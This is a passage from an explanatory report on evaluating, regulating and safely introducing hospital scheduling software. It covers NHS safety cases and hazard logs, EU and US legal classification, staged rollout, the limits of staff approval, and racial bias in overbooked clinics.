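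### A comparison with hospitals that lack the tool

An independent evaluation with a better design has begun, and the theatre tool is one of the first two products it will cover. According to Imperial College London's draft plan, *The NHS Federated Data Platform Evaluation Strategy* (2026), the researchers will run an interrupted time series for each trust and then pool the results. Where public data allow, they will compare each trust with similar ones that lack the tool. They will set their outcomes and methods before the analysis and deliberately include trusts where adoption has been slow.

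Trusts adopted the tool at different times, so a national event such as a strike falls at a different point relative to adoption in each trust. This makes the event less likely to look like an effect of the tool in all of them. A control group also removes the effect of events that affect all hospitals equally. Neither staggered adoption nor a control group removes the effect of a local change, such as a new theatre manager who arrives with the software.

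If the researchers have no outside comparison, they will compare specialties that use the tool heavily with others in the same trust that use it little. This comparison is weaker evidence, because well-organised departments may be both quicker to adopt a new tool and better at filling their lists.

Imperial College London considers randomization neither feasible nor appropriate for products already in use. But NHS England could have randomized the order in which the remaining trusts adopted them. Trusts still waiting would then have been a fair comparison group for those that had started.

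The evaluation's findings are due in 2029. According to *Palantir and the NHS*, by the campaign group EveryDoctor, the government extended the platform's contract in November 2026 to March 2029 while it runs a new tender. The hospitals will therefore use the tool for most or all of that contract before the main evidence on its effects appears.

### What every deployment should log

A hospital can itself collect most of the evidence on whether a scheduler is causing problems, without waiting for a national evaluation. It can do this if it records both what the software proposed and what staff finally did.

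| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Rejected plans | Every plan that a validator or a person rejects, including first attempts, and the rule it broke |
| Changes by staff | The original and final plans, the time of each change and the reason |
| Cancellations | Each cancelled operation, the notice given and the reason, plus any whole list that the hospital cancels |
| Overtime | Minutes worked past the planned end, for each theatre and staff group |
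| Delays to urgent cases | Time from the decision to operate until the operation starts, by level of urgency, including patients still waiting at the end of the day |

The reason schedulers change an assignment matters because different reasons require different fixes. If most changes follow from surgeons' leave that nobody had entered, the hospital needs better data. If the software keeps assigning two operations to one X-ray machine at the same time, it needs a new rule. If schedulers prefer another order, the hospital can compare how the changed and unchanged lists turned out. A short menu of reasons, with space for a comment, takes schedulers little time and can separate well-informed changes from habitual ones, which Duke's averages could not.

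If staff make fewer changes to the software's plans, the software may have improved, or staff may have stopped checking the plans. A hospital can distinguish the two by having an experienced scheduler review a random sample of unchanged plans each month.

Recording reasons is just as useful for cancellations. *The Postponement and Cancellations in Elective Care study* collected data from 78 English trusts for a week in November 2024 and found that they cancelled 9.9% of planned operations within 24 hours of surgery. Acute illness accounted for 23.8% of the recorded reasons and overrunning lists for 14.5%. A scheduler that prevented every cancellation due to an overrun would lower the rate only to about 8.5%. A change that small could easily go unnoticed in the overall rate, as could an increase in overruns during a month when fewer patients were ill.

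The log should include cancelled lists, because leaving them out makes theatre use look higher. If a hospital plans ten lists of equal length, cancels one and uses 80% of the time in the other nine, theatre use is 80% without the cancelled list and 72% with it. *Is theatre utilization a valid performance indicator for NHS operating theatres?* cites older national estimates that hospitals cancelled about 10% of planned sessions, the same proportion as in this example.

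For urgent patients, the hospital should report the average wait, the longest waits, and the share of patients who waited longer than clinicians considered safe. In Yinchuan, where scheduling staff insert emergencies by hand, the log should also record how long each patient waited for staff to find a theatre. This would help distinguish delays caused by slow insertion, which may need a software change, from those caused by full theatres, which need more capacity.

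Hospitals should start logging several months before they introduce the software. Imperial College London has no earlier baseline to compare with the platform's usage data, and NHS England has no record of how many patients hospitals removed from their waiting lists before they had the tool. Staff also change lists made by hand, so a hospital that counts those changes before introducing the software can later tell whether the software's lists need more or less correction.

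## Review before clinical use: safety cases, law and trial running

Before a hospital uses a scheduler, somebody has to decide whether it is safe enough to affect patients. In England, this decision is based on a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In the European Union and the United States, the legal duties depend mainly on the scheduler's purpose, and many schedulers fall outside the strictest rules.

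### England: two safety cases and a named clinician

England has two clinical safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other organisations that use their products. Both require the organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, this officer must be a senior clinician with current professional registration and training in clinical risk. The officer runs or oversees workshops in which staff ask "what if" questions about each function of the software. They record the answers in a hazard log, which lists each possible source of harm, its effect on patients, the controls and the risk that remains. The safety case is the argument, based on this log and test results, that the system is safe to release.

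The supplier and the hospital each need a safety case because they know different things. A supplier can show that its software never double-books an anaesthetist as long as the rota is correct, but only the hospital knows how often its rota is wrong. DCB0160 links the two safety cases by requiring a hospital that buys software to ensure that the manufacturer complies with DCB0129, as NHS Digital's *Applicability of DCB 0129 and DCB 0160* explains.

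The standards cover a publicly funded product if it supports health or social care and influences "real-time or near-real-time direct care", according to NHS Digital's *Step by step guidance*. A policy that reassigns theatres during the day clearly meets this test, and a program that writes tomorrow's operating lists probably does. A model that forecasts next year's demand for theatres does not. Nurse rosters drawn up six weeks ahead are harder to classify, but the guidance strongly recommends following the standards even where they do not apply.

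That guidance overstates the standards' current force by calling them "legally mandated". According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies must "have regard" to the current versions, which is a weaker duty than a duty to comply. Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow for a duty to comply, which can extend to IT suppliers. NHS England expects future revisions to use these powers, but the current versions date from 2018, before the powers existed. Its consultation on revising them closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018).

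As part of the review, NHS England held 11 focus groups with suppliers, care providers and safety officers. Participants wanted to keep the standards mandatory, but they identified AI governance as a gap and considered current compliance checks insufficient. For a learned scheduler, the gap matters most when a new model, prompt or harness makes earlier test results out of date. A hospital can address this without waiting for new standards by naming the scheduler's exact version in its safety case and repeating the tests after every change.

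### One hazard in the log

Suppose a hospital has only one anaesthetist qualified for young children, and a plan books them for a child's hernia repair in theatre 3 at 9:00 and for another child in theatre 7 at 9:30. The most likely harm is that the second child fasts longer than necessary and goes home without the operation. In the worst case, that child needs urgent surgery, and staff have to choose between a dangerous delay and an anaesthetist without the right qualification.

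A double-booking can have any of several causes, and each needs its own control. The figures below are invented for a hypothetical hospital with 250 operating days a year.

| Cause | Days a year without the control | Control | Test of the control | Days a year with the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scheduler ignores or misapplies the rule | 5 | A validator rejects any plan in which this anaesthetist's bookings overlap | Alter 200 past lists to create an overlap and check that the validator rejects them all | Under 0.1 |
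| The rota is wrong about who is on duty or qualified | 2 | The anaesthetic coordinator confirms each name the afternoon before | Plant errors in copies of the rota and count how many the coordinator finds | 0.2 |
| The first operation overruns into the second | 10 | A gap between the two operations, and a qualified colleague on call from a nearby hospital | Replay the lists with real durations and practise the call-out | 1 |

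If the validator missed more than 1.5% of such overlaps, it would have less than a 5% chance of rejecting all 200 altered lists. Rejecting all 200 therefore supports the figure in the top row, but only for the kinds of overlap the testers tried. The tests should include five-minute overlaps and overlaps involving emergency patients or a child entered under an adult procedure code.

The validator does not address the other two causes, because it uses the same faulty rota as the scheduler and has no data on how long the operations will actually take. With all the controls, the expected number of bad days falls from 17 a year to about 1.3, and overruns cause roughly three-quarters of those. A better validator would hardly reduce that number. Putting all planned children's operations in one theatre would help more, because an overrun there would delay the next child without requiring the anaesthetist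 to be in two rooms. Emergencies would still be a problem.

The likelihood label can depend on whether the risk is judged per day or per year. The risk matrix in the NHS's *111 Referral Standard*, a safety case for another NHS system, has five likelihood bands. Its "low" band is for events that "could occur but in the great majority of occasions will not", which fits 1.3 bad days out of 250. But the chance of at least one bad day in a year is about 73%, which sounds more like the "high" band, for events that are "not certain but very possible". The log should therefore give an expected rate next to the label.

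"Initial risk" also needs defining. Safehand, a consultancy that trains people in the standards, reports in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) that organisations interpret "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" in many ways. In this example, the initial risk is 17 days a year if it means the risk without any controls. It is 15.2 days if the coordinator was already confirming names before the scheduler was introduced and the log lists that as an existing control. Two hospitals could therefore enter different numbers for the same risk, and a supplier that counts more of its safeguards as "existing" will appear to have a safer product at the outset.

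### European Union: emergency patients and staff behaviour

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, which must meet requirements on accuracy, risk management and human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists most of the relevant uses, including emergency patient triage (point 5(d)) and the management of workers (point 4(b)). An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties for these uses until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

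The most detailed official guide to the list is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May 2026. Any final text takes precedence over the draft's examples. The draft places systems that schedule medical appointments outside point 5(d), partly because they do not relate to life-threatening emergencies. It also excludes systems that estimate healing time for managing rooms and beds. A program that arranges elective operating lists is similar to both examples, so it is probably not high-risk.

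In its draft, the Commission classes a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk, even if the system makes no clinical assessment. The draft has no example from surgery, but the same reasoning seems to apply to a program that decides which emergency patient gets the next free theatre, or to a trained policy that chooses between a waiting emergency patient and an elective one. If the software is also a medical device, it may be high-risk under a separate part of the Act.

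A hospital cannot avoid the high-risk class by having a nurse approve each decision. The Commission looks at the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. Systems for narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt unless they profile people. A screen that shows each emergency patient's location and temperature without ranking anyone could qualify. Splitting a system into modules does not avoid the high-risk class either, because the Commission treats a ranking module and the scheduler that uses its output as one system.

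Whether a staff scheduler is high-risk depends on the information it uses. The entry on task allocation does not cover assigning work by availability or professional accreditation, so a roster that considers only who is free and who is accredited to take charge of a ward should not be high-risk on that ground. The draft's closest high-risk example is a shop's shift scheduler that ranks workers by punctuality, missed shifts, ratings and how often they decline offers. Software that calls in extra nurses could easily become similar. It would be allocating work by behaviour if it learned which nurses usually accept shifts and offered them the best-paid ones.

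Duke's model uses a surgeon's past operations to predict how long the next one will take. Using that prediction to set a start time is probably not an evaluation of the surgeon, but giving more theatre time to surgeons with shorter predictions would be hard to describe as anything other than an evaluation. Point 4(b) also covers decisions that affect the terms of employment. The Commission excludes minor matters such as the timing of a lunch break within a shift, but a system that changes someone's pay or contracted hours could be high-risk even if it does not take their behaviour into account.

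### United States: administrative software and clinical ranking

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility, such as appointment scheduling, from its definition of a medical device. A program that predicts operation lengths and fills elective lists fits that description well. According to Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026), an industry commentary, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance of January 2026 on clinical decision support does not apply to scheduling software without a clinical decision component. But "prioritization cues" can count as decision support, so a scheduler that ranks patients by clinical need may lose the administrative exclusion.

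Whether the program counts as a medical device depends largely on who ranks the patients. If surgeons mark each patient as urgent or routine and the program places patients accordingly, the surgeons make the clinical decision. If the program estimates urgency from the medical record and shows its ranking to a surgeon, it provides decision support. It can still fall outside device regulation, but only if it meets every criterion in the Act, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out. Two of these are that the recommendation goes to a health care professional and that this person can independently review the basis for it, without relying primarily on the software. A neural network's score, shown without explanation, is unlikely to meet the second. If the program applies its own ranking automatically, nobody reviews a recommendation, and the program is more likely to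 be a device.

The 2026 guidance relaxed the rule on software that gives a single specific solution instead of a list of options. The 2022 version treated such software as a device, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). The FDA has removed that passage and does not intend to enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is unlikely to help a surgical scheduler much, since a queue of patients seldom has only one acceptable order.

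Software that counts as a device must meet the FDA's requirements for its type. Software outside device law is still subject to other rules. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. State staffing laws, such as California's nurse ratios, apply however the hospital produces its roster. For most American theatre schedulers, the main safety review is the hospital's own, as at Duke.

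The three systems can reach different answers for the same product:

| Scheduler | England: DCB standards | EU: high-risk | US: medical device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts operation lengths and arranges elective lists | Probably covered | Probably not | Probably not |
| Ranks emergency patients for the next free theatre | Covered | Probably, on the draft's reasoning | Possibly |
| Rosters nurses by availability and qualifications | Unclear | Probably not, unless it changes terms of employment | No |
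| Offers shifts according to nurses' punctuality or refusals | Unclear | Yes, on the draft's reasoning | No |

The bottom two rows show that the legal class is a poor guide to danger to patients. A roster that leaves a ward without a senior nurse could harm patients even if it was built using only neutral information about staff.

### From written rules to daily use

A hospital can limit the harm from a faulty scheduler by gradually increasing its influence. The thresholds in this sequence are examples, and the clinical safety officer should set the actual ones before seeing any results.

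| Stage | What the hospital does | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Agree the rules | Surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and recovery staff write down the hard constraints, and a programmer puts them into a validator | Every rule has a named owner, and the validator rejects every deliberately broken list but accepts past lists that ran without trouble |
| Replay | The scheduler plans past weeks that its developers did not use for training | The validator rejects fewer than 1 in 100 first attempts, and overtime, unplaced patients and urgent waits are no worse than under the old lists |
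| Silent running | The scheduler plans each day from live data, out of sight of the staff who book patients | A plan arrives on time on at least 59 of 60 days, and staff have found the cause of every rejected plan |
| Supervised use | A planner approves each list for two theatres that do routine adult operations | For eight weeks no infeasible plan reaches a patient, and planners catch planted errors as often as the safety case assumes |
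| Monitored use | The hospital adds theatres a few at a time | Not applicable, but the hospital returns to manual planning if a measure crosses an agreed limit |

Silent running tests how the scheduler handles incomplete data. A replay rarely does, because past records are usually complete by the time researchers see them. On a live morning, the scheduler has to produce a plan from whatever data is available at 6 am, when a procedure code may be missing, a surgeon's leave may not be in the system yet, or the overnight data transfer may have failed.

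For the trial run to work, the scheduler's output has to stay hidden from the staff who plan operations, unlike at Duke, where some of the planning staff started using it early. Reviewers can still compare the hidden plan with the real one each evening, once the operation lengths are known. They should look closely at cases where the scheduler left out a patient whom staff treated, or filled a gap that staff had kept for an emergency.

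Silent running does not show how a scheduler's decisions add up over time, because staff do not act on them. Each day, the scheduler starts from the waiting list that human planners left the day before. Suppose it would postpone one difficult patient every day. In silent running, staff operate on these patients anyway, so no backlog forms, but after a month of real use 20 could be waiting. A replay that carries the waiting list forward from week to week can reveal this backlog, so silent running does not replace it.

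Silent running is also too short to rule out rare errors. After 60 days without a double-booked anaesthetist, the true rate could still be almost 5% of days, or about 12 a year. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, a hospital would need about 300 operating days without an error, which would take more than a year. Testing the controls with deliberately broken plans is much faster.

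Supervised use has similar limits. Two theatres produce 80 lists in eight weeks. If 30% of lists normally overrun, chance alone could put the observed rate between about 20% and 40%. The hospital can therefore detect a large increase in overruns at this stage, but not a rise from 30% to 35%. It can learn more from the next stage if it randomizes the order in which theatres adopt the scheduler.

A hospital can return to manual planning only if it has people who can still do it. In Yinchuan, where software cut the daily work from seven hours to two, a failure could leave the team five hours short, even if its members had kept up their skills. A hospital should therefore practise a manual day regularly, keep a copy of the latest accepted plan outside the scheduling system, and agree who will drop other work to help.

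The limits that trigger a return to manual planning should be specific. One infeasible list that reaches the morning of surgery could suspend automatic planning for that type of list, while a rise in waits for urgent surgery could suspend it everywhere. The manager on duty should have the authority to suspend it without first proving that the software was at fault, and it can stay suspended until the problem has been investigated.

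### Why approval by a person can fail

A planner's approval of every list, which many hospitals will want to rely on, is a weaker control than it appears, partly because planners have so little time. In Yinchuan, schedulers spend about 30 minutes checking the assignments for more than 200 operations, or at most nine seconds each. That may be enough time to notice an odd room or a nurse from the wrong group, but not to consider who else needs the same anaesthetist. Even a plan with only 40 operations contains 780 pairs that could conflict over a person or a machine, and the two operations in a pair may be on different pages.

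The planners in the Dutch radiotherapy study by Vieira and colleagues lacked the time to check most patients fully, although they were experts evaluating a new system. Busy planners who approve lists routinely are unlikely to be more thorough.

Rare errors make the task even harder. Suppose that 10 plans in 1,000 have a serious error, and that a planner spots seven of them but also queries 5% of the sound plans. The planner will raise about 57 queries, and about 50 of them will be false alarms. After being wrong seven times out of eight, most people would query less, and the daily results would seem to justify it. Someone who approved all 1,000 plans unread would be right 99% of the time. As the scheduler improves, the planner also gets less practice at recognising a bad plan.

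The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include two in which human oversight has little effect. In one, an algorithm sets drivers' pay under formal human oversight, but appeals rarely change the result. In the other, administrators depend on a system to assign teachers and doctors to posts, so its output is decisive in practice. Both examples illustrate the law and are not evidence about real workplaces. The published evaluations from Duke, Yinchuan and the London hospitals do not measure how often staff approved a faulty plan, so the size of the problem in hospital scheduling is unknown.

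People can also trust a scheduler too little, as Duke's staff did when their changes made bookings less accurate on average. Telling planners to be more sceptical would probably have made that worse. Directing their attention to information the software lacks is more useful, with the search for overlaps left to a validator. The screen could prompt planners to confirm who will anaesthetise the two children at 9:30, or whether the patient in theatre 5 still needs an interpreter, instead of asking them to approve a whole list.

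A hospital can measure how well approval works by planting errors in plans during supervised use, as long as a separate block stops those plans from reaching patients. If planners catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the safety case should use a catch rate of about 60% and note that 20 errors give only a rough estimate. The same applies to the coordinator who confirms the anaesthetic rota. The hazard log used a catch rate of nine in ten for this person. At six in ten, wrong rotas would cause 0.8 bad days a year instead of 0.2.

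### Overbooked clinics and longer waits for Black patients

Even a plan that obeys every rule and passes a careful review can treat one group of patients worse than another. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied how this happens in outpatient clinics that use machine learning to predict which patients will miss their appointments. These clinics overbook some slots so that doctors don't sit idle. The scheduling program minimises a weighted total of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and overtime by putting the patients most likely to be absent in the overbooked slots or right after them.

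For example, a clinic books two patients into one 30-minute slot. If both come, one of them, with equal chance, waits 30 minutes. Patients in group A attend 90% of the time and patients in group B 60%. Two patients from group A would both come 81% of the time, but two from group B only 36% of the time, so the program double-books group B. A group B patient who attends has a 60% chance of finding the other patient there, and so waits nine minutes on average. A group A patient with a slot to themselves does not wait. Double-booking to make up for missed appointments therefore delays only the group B patients who kept theirs.

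Samorani and colleagues applied state-of-the-art scheduling methods to data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients had a higher predicted risk of missing appointments. Under the resulting schedules, Black patients waited about 30% longer than other patients. Such a gap can arise without a rule about race. In *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher, Harris points out that some patients miss appointments because of transport problems beyond their control. The press release presents the 30% gap as applying to doctors' offices in general, which goes further than one clinic's data supports.

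The researchers' correction changes what the program minimises. In simplified form, if W_g is the expected waiting time of group *g*, the new objective is

c_wait × (the largest W_g) + c_idle × idle time + c_over × overtime.

The usual objective adds up all patients' waiting times, so short waits for one group can offset a long wait for another. Under the new objective, the program can reduce the waiting cost only by shortening the wait of the group expected to wait longest. In tests by Samorani and colleagues on simulated and real data, the new objective eliminated the racial gap at a cost similar to that of the standard method.

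Fairness may worsen schedules so little because many schedules are almost equally good. Suppose two double-booked patients each have a 60% chance of attending, and the clinic replaces one with a patient from the other group who has a 62% chance. The probability that both patients attend rises from 36% to 37.2%, which adds about 22 seconds to the expected wait. A program that minimises only the total cost will never make this swap, however many times the same group has waited.

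Samorani and colleagues also tried methods that do not use race explicitly, and none achieved both efficiency and fairness. Removing race from the data is unlikely to solve the problem, because facts such as past attendance can carry much of the same information. But a hospital would need legal advice before putting race into the scheduling objective, although it can measure the gap without doing so.

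### Checking who bears the delays in theatre

Hospitals do not normally book two patients into one theatre at the same time, so the 30% figure does not carry over to surgery, but the same mechanism can operate there. The last patient on an operating list is the most exposed to delays and cancellations. A program might put patients whose operation lengths are uncertain last, so that an overrun does not delay anyone else. It might also leave patients with long predicted operations on the waiting list because two shorter operations fit in the same time. Patients in both groups may more often be disabled, have several illnesses or need an interpreter.

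Suppose a hospital cancels 8% of operations in the last position on the list and 2% of the others. One group of patients is last 40% of the time, and everyone else 20%. The group's cancellation rate is then 4.4%, more than a third higher than the 3.2% for other patients, although staff cancel operations by the same rule for everyone.

A hospital that watched only cancellations would take a long time to notice the problem, because it would need about 4,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 4.4% and 3.2%. Detecting the difference in list position, 40% against 20%, would take only about 80 patients in each group. The hospital can also measure list position during replay and silent running, before the scheduler has delayed anyone.

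Before supervised use begins, the hospital should compare list positions, planned waits and postponements by ethnicity, sex, age, disability, language and neighbourhood. Once it begins, the hospital should compare actual delays and cancellations across the same groups. Both comparisons should be among patients with similar clinical urgency, since some differences have a medical reason. For example, patients who may be infectious often go last so that staff can clean the theatre thoroughly afterwards. If a gap has no medical reason, the hospital can enter it in the hazard log and test a control, such as limiting how often the scheduler may postpone the same patient.
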